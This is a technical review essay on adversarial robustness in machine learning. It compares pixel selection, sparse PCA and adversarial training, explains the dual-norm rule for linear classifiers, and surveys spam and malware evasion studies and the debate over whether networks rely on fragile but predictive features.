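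*Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) provides some related evidence. It found that classifiers trained to minimize the number of errors directly were more robust than those trained with the hinge or logistic loss, under an attack that used a substitute model, but had little advantage on easily separated data like MNIST. The loss could still be an explanation here, because digits that are normally easy to separate are no longer so under an attack of 0.2. Solving the adversarial problem to convergence, with and without the low-ranked pixels, and comparing both loss and accuracy would settle the question with little computation.

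Selection may have beaten adversarial training of a linear model, but that is a weak baseline, and the result is far from showing that selection can beat adversarial training in general. The linear classifier had about 75% robust accuracy on two digits. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image, and it kept 92.86% robust accuracy on all ten digits at the same budget of 0.2.

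### What the ranking keeps and what it misses

Tsipras and colleagues call this signal size a correlation. In the conference version, they wrote that a feature's robustness is "characterized by the strength of its correlation with the correct label", but this sentence is missing from the final version.

On MNIST, the difference between signal and correlation is easy to overlook because every pixel that passes the threshold is strongly correlated with the label. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and with balanced classes a pixel with a signal of 0.2 must have a true correlation of at least 0.4. But a strongly correlated pixel doesn't always pass the threshold, because a faint pixel could, like feature A, have a perfect correlation and a signal far below the budget.

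Some of the pixels at the bottom of the ranking carry no information. Tsipras and colleagues compare them to coin tosses. In N tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N, so a finite sample nearly always shows a slight imbalance. Similarly, a pixel unrelated to the digit will look slightly correlated with it in the training images, and ordinary training will give it some weight. For a pixel whose typical brightness is 0.3, a sample of about 11,700 images gives an accidental signal of around 0.003, about 70 times smaller than the budget.

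Removing these accidental correlations doesn't reduce accuracy on new images, because they don't exist there. Removing a real but weak correlation does reduce it, as in the theorems. Accidental correlations also shrink as the sample grows, while real ones remain. The experiment doesn't separate the two kinds, so some of the robustness gained by selection may have come from discarding noise.

Ranking pixels one at a time can also discard something valuable. In the theoretical model, the weak features are independent once the label is known, but neighbouring pixels in an image vary together. Take an invented case with two features:

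$$x_1 = 0.3\,y + n \qquad\quad x_2 = n$$

Here n is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second feature has no signal, so any ranking would drop it. But subtracting it from the first cancels the noise and leaves 0.3y. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift this difference by at most 0.2, so a classifier that uses both features has 100% robust accuracy. Without the second feature, standard accuracy falls to 73% and robust accuracy to 66%. This is a good reason to treat the threshold as a rule of thumb. In the final version of their paper, Tsipras and colleagues say only that they "roughly expect" a feature above it to help.

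### Other ways to limit the attacker's leverage

No one seems to have published a replication of the pixel-ranking result on harder images. But several other methods also change a classifier's inputs to make it more robust, and they help show which part of the idea is responsible for any improvement.

Some methods choose what to keep for each image individually. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) put a sparsifying front end before a linear classifier. The front end represents each image by a small number of coefficients and discards the rest. Small ℓ∞ attacks could reduce the undefended classifier to 0% accuracy. With the front end, accuracy fell by only 1% when the attacker knew the classifier but ignored the front end, and by 4% when the attacker took both into account.

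The follow-up, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), proved that such a front end reduces the attack's effect on a linear classifier by a factor of roughly K/N, where N is the number of inputs and K is the number of coefficients needed to represent the image. If 40 coefficients are enough for a 784-pixel image, the effect falls to about a twentieth. The proof treats the classifier's weights as random and holds with high probability over them, so the factor is only a guide for trained classifiers, whose weights are not random.

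Robustness can also be improved without dropping any pixels. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white before classification, which raised the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier from 0% to 74.64%. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding usually removes a moderate change. The classifier still receives all the weakly correlated pixels, but the attacker can no longer change most of them. This fits the view that vulnerability depends on the size of the signal relative to what the attacker can change, not on weak correlation. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, and an attack that relies on gradients needs a way around this.

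### Sparse principal components

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) ran a more recent test in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. They started from principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces an image's pixels with a smaller set of weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. In sparse PCA, most of the weights in each component are zero. On MNIST they kept about 5% of the weights, so each component depended on around 39 of the 784 pixels.

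This limits how many pixels an attacker can use to change any one component. It doesn't select inputs by their correlation with the label, because neither kind of PCA uses the labels. It also doesn't necessarily remove any pixels, since 100 to 200 components of 39 pixels each can together cover the whole image.

Steunou and colleagues derived exact robustness certificates for a linear classifier on top of the components. If W is the matrix that turns pixels into components and u holds the classifier's weights on them, an ℓ∞ attacker can't change the decision on an image with margin m as long as

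$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\|W^{\top}u\|_1}$$

This is the usual ε‖w‖₁ penalty, because Wᵀu gives each pixel's effective weight. With more than two classes, the same condition must hold for the margin over each competing class. For an ℓ2 attacker, the ℓ2 norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

If a component uses k pixels and its squared weights add up to 1, its absolute weights add up to at most √k, which is 28 for 784 pixels and 6.2 for 39. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can then shift a component that uses all 784 pixels by up to 2.8, but one that uses 39 by at most 0.62. This smaller shift helps only if the margin doesn't shrink by as much. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity improves their certificates "for a given margin" but doesn't guarantee that margin.

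For the experiments they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network that has two hidden layers, so the exact certificates don't apply. They used all ten MNIST digits and a harder task, telling airplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The white-box attacks were the one-step gradient attack, 40-step PGD and a variant with momentum. They also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

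Accuracy on unmodified images was nearly the same for both kinds of PCA. Under the one-step ℓ∞ attack on MNIST, the differences were large:

| Budget | Ordinary PCA | Sparse PCA |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | below 80% | above 95% |
| ε = 0.2 | near chance | about 70% |

Steunou and colleagues report an even wider gap under PGD and the momentum attack, and a similar pattern on the photographs at lower accuracies. The advantage was slight under Square Attack. This may be because Square Attack is weaker, but part of the white-box advantage could also have come from gradients that were less useful to the attacker. They didn't run AutoAttack or compare sparse PCA with adversarial training. As a rough comparison, the adversarially trained network of Tsipras and colleagues kept 92.86% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.2 under PGD, while sparse PCA kept about 70% under a weaker, one-step attack.

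The gains were also smaller under ℓ2 attacks, at least on MNIST. This makes sense because an ℓ2 attacker can shift a component of unit length by exactly ε, however many pixels the component uses. Steunou and colleagues also credit the ℓ2 gains to shrinking norms, but their general bound doesn't support this. The bound depends on the most W can stretch a change to the image, which is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for sparse components of unit length. Something else, such as larger margins, probably produced the ℓ2 gains.

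So the study supports the claim that relying on fewer pixels can make a classifier harder to attack with ℓ∞ perturbations, even when nobody checks which pixels predict the label. This is narrower than the claim about strongly correlated features.

### Why ranking pixels fails on photographs

MNIST suits pixel ranking unusually well. The digits are centred, similar in size and always bright on a dark background, so a pixel near the lower left of the image is reliably more likely to contain ink in one digit than in another. In photographs, a dog may be on the left or the right, black or white, in sunlight or in shade, so the pixel at any fixed position gives almost no information about whether the picture contains a dog.

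A simple change to MNIST shows how badly this can go. Take equal numbers of 5s and 7s and invert the brightness of a randomly chosen half of each, so that black becomes white. If a pixel had average brightness μ in the 7s, it now has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same is true in the 5s, so every pixel has a signal of exactly zero, and any threshold above zero would remove every pixel. People could still read the digits easily because the shapes are intact. The information is in how pixels relate to one another, such as where the edges are, and no single pixel contains it.

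Photographs are rarely this extreme, and some pairs of classes differ in average brightness or colour. For instance, airplanes often appear against a bright sky, which may make them fairly easy to tell from frogs. Perturbation budgets for photographs are also smaller. Tsipras and colleagues used 4/255, or about 0.016, for CIFAR-10, so a few pixels might pass the threshold for some pairs. But a classifier that used only those pixels would rely mostly on the background, and it would have little information for telling cats from dogs.

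Useful features for photographs therefore have to combine many pixels, and people can sometimes design them by hand. For traffic signs, *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* added a feature that extracts the sign's colour, which blocked more than 90% of attacks that tried to get a sign of one colour classified as a sign of another. The feature can't help when both signs are the same colour, and most recognition tasks have no property as convenient as colour.

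For combined features, the rule of comparing the signal with ε also needs to change. If a feature is a weighted sum v·x of the pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by up to ε‖v‖₁, so the comparison becomes

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,(v\cdot x)\,]\,\big| \quad\text{against}\quad \varepsilon\,\|v\|_1$$

A single pixel has ‖v‖₁ = 1, so its threshold is the original one. The difference between two neighbouring pixels has ‖v‖₁ = 2, so its signal must be twice as large to be equally robust. The features inside a deep network are not weighted sums, and there is usually no short formula for how far an attacker can move them. Selecting the robust ones would first require attacking each feature to test it.

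## Does the answer change with the kind of attack?

Dropping weak features protects a linear classifier from an attacker who can change every input a little, but it can reduce its robustness to an attacker who changes a few inputs a lot, because the classifier then depends on fewer inputs. Spammers and malware authors mostly make the second kind of attack, rewording a phrase or adding a few lines of code. Researchers who studied them were warning against feature selection years before Tsipras and colleagues found it very effective on MNIST.

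### The dual-norm rule

For a linear classifier, the smallest change that reverses a decision has an exact formula. It is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the furthest that a change of size 1 can move the score:

$$\text{smallest change that reverses the decision} = \frac{y\,(w\cdot x+b)}{\|w\|_*}$$

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's budget works.

| Attack | The attacker's best move | Dual norm of the weights |
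|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Move every feature by the same amount, against the sign of its weight | Sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | Move each feature in proportion to its weight | Euclidean length of the weights, ‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | Spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight | Largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞ |

Suppose one feature has a signal of 1, a hundred others have a signal of 0.1 each, and an example's features all equal their class averages. The table gives the size of change to this example that reverses the decision of each of four linear classifiers.

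| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the hundred weak features | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| All features, weights proportional to signal | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| All features, equal weights | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

The average of the weak features has a margin of only 0.1, and each of its weights is 0.01. The smallest perturbation that can fool it is the margin divided by the sum of the weights (1) in ℓ∞, by their Euclidean length (0.1) in ℓ2, and by the largest weight (0.01) in ℓ1, which gives 0.1, 1 and 10. The corresponding figure for the strong feature is 1 in all three norms, so choosing it over the weak ones makes the classifier ten times harder to fool in ℓ∞, ten times easier in ℓ1, and equally hard in ℓ2.

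A classifier can also use both. The best that any linear classifier can achieve on this example is the norm of the signals themselves, measured the way the attacker's budget is. That is the largest signal (1) for ℓ∞, their Euclidean length (1.41) for ℓ2 and their sum (11) for ℓ1. So the weak features add nothing to the best possible ℓ∞ robustness, but each adds its full signal to the best possible ℓ1 robustness. (This leaves out noise, which moves individual examples towards the boundary or away from it.)

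An ℓ0 attacker can set a few features to any allowed value. If values must stay between −1 and 1, the attacker needs one change to reverse the strong feature and ten to reverse the average of the weak ones.

The dual norm also determines which penalty suits which attacker during training. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about support vector machines. Under mild conditions, it equates training against worst-case perturbations uᵢ with ordinary training plus a penalty:

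$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i \|u_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-u_i)+b)\big]_+ \;=\; \min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

Here [z]₊ is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty is outside the loss, unlike in adversarial training, because the attacker has one budget c for the whole training set instead of a separate one for each example. Training against ℓ∞ attacks uses an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero. Training against ℓ1 attacks instead penalizes the largest weight. This pushes the weights towards equal size and keeps most features in use.

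### The trade-off model under an ℓ2 attacker

The model Tsipras and colleagues used for their trade-off depends on ℓ∞ in the same way. An attacker who shifts each of d weak features by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, which grows with the number of features. The two classes' averages on these features are 2η√d apart. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, both this distance and the accuracy of the pooled features stay constant. For any fixed ε, an attacker can therefore move an example of one class all the way to the other once there are enough weak features.

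With 10,000 weak features and a signal of 0.03, the class averages are a Euclidean distance of 6 apart, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 lets an attacker move an input by up to that same distance. An ℓ2 budget of 0.06 lowers the accuracy of the weak features' average only from 99.87% to 99.84%.

As the ℓ2 budget grows, the strong feature fails before the average of the weak features does. At a budget of 1.5, the attacker can always flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 0% robust accuracy, while the average still has 93.3%. The average does better than the strong feature at every ℓ2 budget. Just below a budget of 1, where the attacker can't yet flip the strong feature, that feature is right 95% of the time and the average is right 97.7% of the time. Keeping only the strong feature restored robustness to the ℓ∞ attacker, but it would lower both the classifier's accuracy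 and its ℓ2 robustness.

### Spam, malware and missing features

An email filter typically records which words a message contains, and a spammer wants to change as few words as possible. With yes-or-no features, the number of changes is both the ℓ0 and the ℓ1 size of the attack, so the dual-norm rule favours many small weights.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier against an adversary who could delete up to K features from each example by setting them to zero. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the margin, so the classifier has to learn weights that still work without them. On MNIST, they trained on 50 images per digit for twelve pairs of easily confused digits. When they deleted up to 150 pixels from the test images, their classifier lost less accuracy than an ordinary support vector machine. On a public set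 of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, their classifier made fewer errors than the ordinary one even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the ordinary one overfitted its 50 training emails.

The test deleted pixels at random, so these results show robustness to missing features more than to a deliberate attack. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, showed how relying on even a perfectly correlated feature can leave a classifier vulnerable. If one feature always equals the label, ordinary training with an ℓ2 penalty will probably put most of the weight on it, and an adversary who removes that feature leaves the classifier with little useful information. They instead limited the size of each weight, to get classifiers that "hedge their bets as much as possible".

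In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik tested feature selection directly. They ranked features by how much more often each appears in one class than in the other. For yes-or-no features and equally common classes, this difference is twice the signal size |E[yx]|, so they used the same ranking criterion that Tsipras and colleagues later applied to pixels.

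Their largest experiment used emails from the company Enron, with 3,172 for training and 2,000 for testing in each of five rounds, half of them spam. They kept between 5 and 1,000 words as features and trained four kinds of classifier, including a neural network. The simulated spammer started from the email it wanted to send and searched for a small edit that would pass the filter, with limits on the number of queries and the total amount of change. The classifiers usually needed more features to reach their lowest error under attack than without an attacker. The same ranking led to the opposite advice, to keep more features, because each word this attacker changes counts toward its limit.

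Feature selection gives spammers another way around the filter. If the filter uses "money" as a feature but has dropped "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and lose nothing. Li and Vorobeychik found that such substitutions made attacks much easier. They tried merging interchangeable words into a single feature, which often worked well on the Enron emails but relatively poorly on another spam collection. Their more general method trained a linear classifier against a simulated spammer while still applying an ℓ1 penalty. As the simulated spammer was allowed more queries, the resulting classifier used more features.

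### Spreading the weight evenly

Demontis and colleagues compared penalties on the same data. They trained support vector machines on spam, using the 200 most informative words, and on PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords that can indicate malware. Each training set had 500 examples. As the attacker changed more words or keywords, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly.

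They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 to make each classifier label it an 8. One attack had an ℓ1 budget of 2,000 grey levels, enough to switch about eight pixels from black to white, and the other had an ℓ2 budget of 250. The penalty on the largest weight protected better against the ℓ1 attack, and the standard ℓ2 penalty protected better against the ℓ2 attack, as the theorem predicts. A single image is only an illustration, though. They also didn't test ℓ∞ attacks, where the sparse classifier should have done best.

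The clearest numbers come from Android malware. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) studied Drebin, a detector that applies a linear support vector machine to yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code. Their data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They retrained the detector with upper and lower limits on every weight. They then let an attacker who knew the weights change features in order of importance, as long as the malware still worked.

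| | Ordinary Drebin | Drebin with limited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, on average | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes that cut detection to 60% | 2 | 15 |

These detection rates are for a threshold at which 1% of harmless apps raise a false alarm. Without an attack, limiting the weights lowered detection only slightly. However, an attacker who changes enough features can make malware look just like a harmless app to the detector, and then no choice of weights will help.

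Before training, Demontis and colleagues cut more than a million features to the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and harmless apps. This did not significantly affect accuracy. Their experiment therefore supports spreading the weight over the features a detector keeps, but gives less support for keeping every feature.

### Selection that takes the attacker into account

Feature selection can improve security against these attackers if it considers what they are able to change. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2016, chose features to maximize

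$$G(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta)$$

where θ is the set of features, G the accuracy without an attack, and S the average number of changes needed to evade the classifier. The constant λ sets how much security counts. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, and at each step it retrains the classifier and attacks it to measure S.

On spam, Zhang and colleagues started from 500 words and compared their method with ordinary feature selection, which maximizes accuracy alone. The spammer could change up to 20 words. The two methods did not differ statistically significantly without an attack, but theirs was always significantly better under attack. On PDF malware, their method was better in most cases, but few of the differences were significant when the attacker knew the classifier.

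The PDF results suggest why the method worked. Removing content from a malicious PDF can break it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. This makes keywords that indicate a harmless file easy to fake and keywords that indicate malware hard to remove. The method mostly chose keywords that were more frequent in malware. Neither correlation nor signal size would distinguish the two kinds of keyword.

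But the comparison was between two ways of choosing the same number of features. It shows that some selections are safer than others, but not whether selecting features is safer than keeping them all.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence against a simple rule of spreading the weight evenly. They trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the number of changes needed to evade it. They suggested that evenness ignores the distribution of the data. More precisely, under the dual-norm rule, the number of changes depends on the margin as well as the largest weight, so a filter with even weights and tiny margins is still easy to evade.

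### Is it fair to count changes?

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, objected to how these studies measured security. They argued that changing five words out of ten is a much bigger alteration than changing five out of a thousand, so a fair comparison should divide the attack's size by the largest size possible for that number of features.

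They trained linear classifiers to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST, with an ℓ1 penalty that left between 10 and 784 pixels in use. Before any adjustment, fooling the classifier that used all 784 pixels took an ℓ1 change three times as large as fooling the one that used 10. The ℓ2 change needed was about the same for every classifier except the 10-pixel one. After the adjustment, the 10-pixel classifier looked more secure against every attack, but it lost about 4.5% in accuracy.

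The unadjusted results match the dual-norm rule for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The paper's claims about ℓ∞ are inconsistent. According to one sentence, the distance shrinks as pixels are removed, but the rest of the argument requires it to grow. The adjusted ℓ∞ distance, which should equal the unadjusted one, is also ten times larger with 10 pixels. The adjusted ℓ1 figure is doubtful too, because a threefold drop in distance and a 78-fold drop in the number of pixels should raise it 26-fold, but the paper reports a fourfold rise.

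Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on what limits the attacker. A spammer who has to change five words does the same work whether the filter reads ten words or a thousand, so the plain count better measures that attacker's effort. Bao and colleagues' best argument is their finding that successful attacks on the smaller classifiers differed more statistically from normal images. That would help a defender who also runs a detector for unusual inputs, but it doesn't make the classifier itself harder to fool.

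### Few-pixel attacks on deep networks

Attackers can also fool image classifiers by changing a few pixels completely. The current standard test is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free random search. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes a network trained against such attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified 67.0% of unaltered images correctly, and 41.6% when the attacker could change 10 of the 1,024 pixels. An improved version of the training raised accuracy under attack to 52.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 64.3%.

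The strength of the attack matters here too. The two gradient-based attacks alone would have put the first network's robust accuracy at about 57%, but the random search lowered it to 41.6%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why gradients can be unreliable in this setting. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but changing a pixel completely is a large one. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.

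The dual-norm rule is therefore of limited use for deep networks, because it treats the score as linear in the input, and these measurements show that a linear approximation is poor for changes of this size. Relying on few inputs could still make deep networks vulnerable, as the rule implies, but testing this would require attacking networks that use different numbers of inputs. No recent study seems to have done this with few-pixel attacks.

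Sparse PCA would be a good place to start, since the certificates Steunou and colleagues derived for it cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The effect of an ℓ1 attack on a component depends on the component's largest weight, which limits how far changing one pixel can move it. If the squared weights add up to 1, the largest weight is at least 1/√k, where k is the number of pixels the component uses. It is therefore at least 0.16 for a component that uses 39 pixels, but can be as low as 0.036 for one that uses all 784. Spreading a component from 39 pixels to 784 can make it up to four and a half times harder to move by changing one pixel, but makes it easier to move by changing them all.

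## Do real image classifiers rely on predictive but fragile features?

The evidence so far comes mostly from artificial data and simple classifiers. For deep networks trained on photographs, the best-known evidence is a pair of experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. They kept the training method the same and changed the training images. One experiment tried to remove the fragile features from the images, and the other tried to make fragile features the only ones from which a network could learn the right classes.

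### Removing fragile features with a robust network's help

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output, and treated these as the features the network uses.
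3. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x.
4. They gave the adjusted image the label of x.

Starting from a random image is meant to make all other features useless for predicting the label. The rebuilt image may keep some of the starting image's fine detail, but that detail is unrelated to the label. This assumes that matching the robust network's features leaves the others unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

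They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images and tested it on normal test images. As a control, they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
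| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

So a network trained without any attacked images had 48% robust accuracy at the smaller budget, about ten times as much as a network trained in the ordinary way on the original images. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second attack with a different loss, and neither lowered the accuracy by more than two points. Networks with other designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt images did not just encode the robust network's weights.

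Training on the rebuilt images still gave the new network only part of the robustness. At ε = 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on the normal test images. Some of the drop therefore came from overfitting, and some from the difference between rebuilt and normal images.

Using this for feature selection requires a robust network to begin with, and that network has higher standard and robust accuracy than the new one. The experiment shows that ordinary training on the right images can produce some robustness, but it doesn't provide a way to find such images without adversarial training.

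### Teaching the right classes with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary network. They chose a wrong target class for each training image and altered the image using 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so an imperceptibly altered picture of a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

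They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list, so that all cats are labeled "deer" and all deer are labeled "dogs". Random targets make the visible content of an image nearly useless for predicting its new label, while fixed targets make it misleading. A network that learned from visible shapes under the fixed rule would call a normal cat a deer and score close to zero.

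They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, using an ℓ2 budget of 3. This dataset groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

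Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. (CIFAR-10 is the cleaner test. Of the 203 ImageNet categories in the restricted set, 118 are dogs, so if the test images keep those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%.)

The new networks could perform this well only by learning something from the perturbations that also holds for normal images. Perturbations that just exploited a quirk of the original network would not have helped them recognize real cats. The fixed-target result is especially striking because, on normal CIFAR-10 images, the fragile features and the visible content corresponded to different labels. The network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label it had learned to associate with the visible content 16.2% of the time.

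The result reversed in a control that used perturbations from a robust network. With fixed targets, the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Small perturbations made with a robust network seldom change that network's prediction, so a new network has little to learn from except the visible content.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This is what one would expect if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share fragile features.

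### Fragile does not mean weakly correlated

These results support the claim that networks use features that are both useful and fragile. They don't show that each feature is weakly correlated with the label, because the relabelling experiment would give much the same results if the features were strongly correlated with it.

Feature A from the invented example always equals 0.01 times the label. If an attacker shifts it by 0.02 towards the other class and then switches the label, it predicts the new label perfectly, and a classifier trained on it would score 100% on normal data. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. If the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 and then switches the label, the best classifier for the relabelled data would score 99.4% on normal data, even though it would associate the strong feature with the wrong class. A high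 score can therefore come from one perfectly correlated feature or from thousands of weakly correlated ones.

The score also doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on fragile features. With 1,000 weak features instead of 10,000, the same procedure gives only 31%. The weak features are still useful, but the strong feature now usually outweighs them. Likewise, the 43.7% on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that fragile features provide 43.7 points of a normal network's accuracy.

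The most direct evidence on whether fragile features are individually weak is Goh's linear test on trucks and frogs. Fragile directions were highly predictive only in combination, as the weak-feature account predicts. But the test covered only linear features and two classes, and a deep network could compute nonlinear fragile features that are strongly predictive on their own.

### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

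An attacker who pushes an image towards "cat" also slightly changes its robust features. Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the new networks could have learned from these slight changes instead of from fragile features.

In reply, Ilyas and colleagues gave an example of how this could happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Each image gets a random new label, so the labels start out unrelated to the feature. The attack then adds 0.1 when the new label is "cat" and subtracts 0.1 when it is "dog", which creates a slight correlation. A linear classifier trained on this feature would give it a small positive weight, and any positive weight classifies every normal cat and dog image correctly.

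To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could calculate exactly. He trained a linear classifier on those features alone, using the relabelled images. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so robust features can account for a good part of the 63.3%. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since non-linear robust features could leak too. Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.

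With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Leakage can't help there because, in the cat and dog example, an image with the new label "cat" started as a dog, so the attack moves the feature only from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates "dog". Ilyas and colleagues replied that this was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets, and Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was on firmer ground. The 43.7% is therefore much better evidence for fragile features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

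Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might instead be copying the old one, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that it could not be copying weights, because networks with different designs also learned from the images. They accepted that it was acquiring the old network's features, which was their own hypothesis. Copied features would help the new network classify normal images only if they were predictive on those images.

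### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Some adversarial examples may not exploit useful features, even if many do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built examples that fool one network without changing anything similar networks respond to. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10. At each step, his attack changed the image to push the target network towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the correct one.

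With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks.

| Attack used to make the training images | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
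| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from the images his attack produced. This alone doesn't prove that the perturbations carried no useful feature, because with fixed targets the visible content could have outweighed a weak one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats the experiment with random targets, so that the visible content doesn't mislead the network. The new network scored 11.3%, barely above guessing.

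Nakkiran's table also shows that, with ordinary PGD and an ℓ∞ budget, the network followed the visible content more often than the fragile features, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues reported for ℓ2. Other groups' fixed-target scores on CIFAR-10 vary too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 33.4%, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) report 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. All of these are well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the basic result holds, but its size depends heavily on the attack and the training.

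Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile feature. He generated images that were all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, added noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. A deep network trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after one pass through the data. But after it had trained long enough to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

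Keeping only the strong features would leave this network just as fragile. Every pixel in these images has a correlation of about 0.8 with the label and a signal 80 times larger than the attack, so a filter would keep them all, whether it ranked pixels by correlation or by signal size. The vulnerability comes from how the network fits the mislabelled examples. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, would be another cause inside the network.

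Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist, but said that fixing them would not be enough, because the fragile features would remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's images do not transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing from training on them, which supports the link between transfer and useful features.

### Can fragile and robust features be separated?

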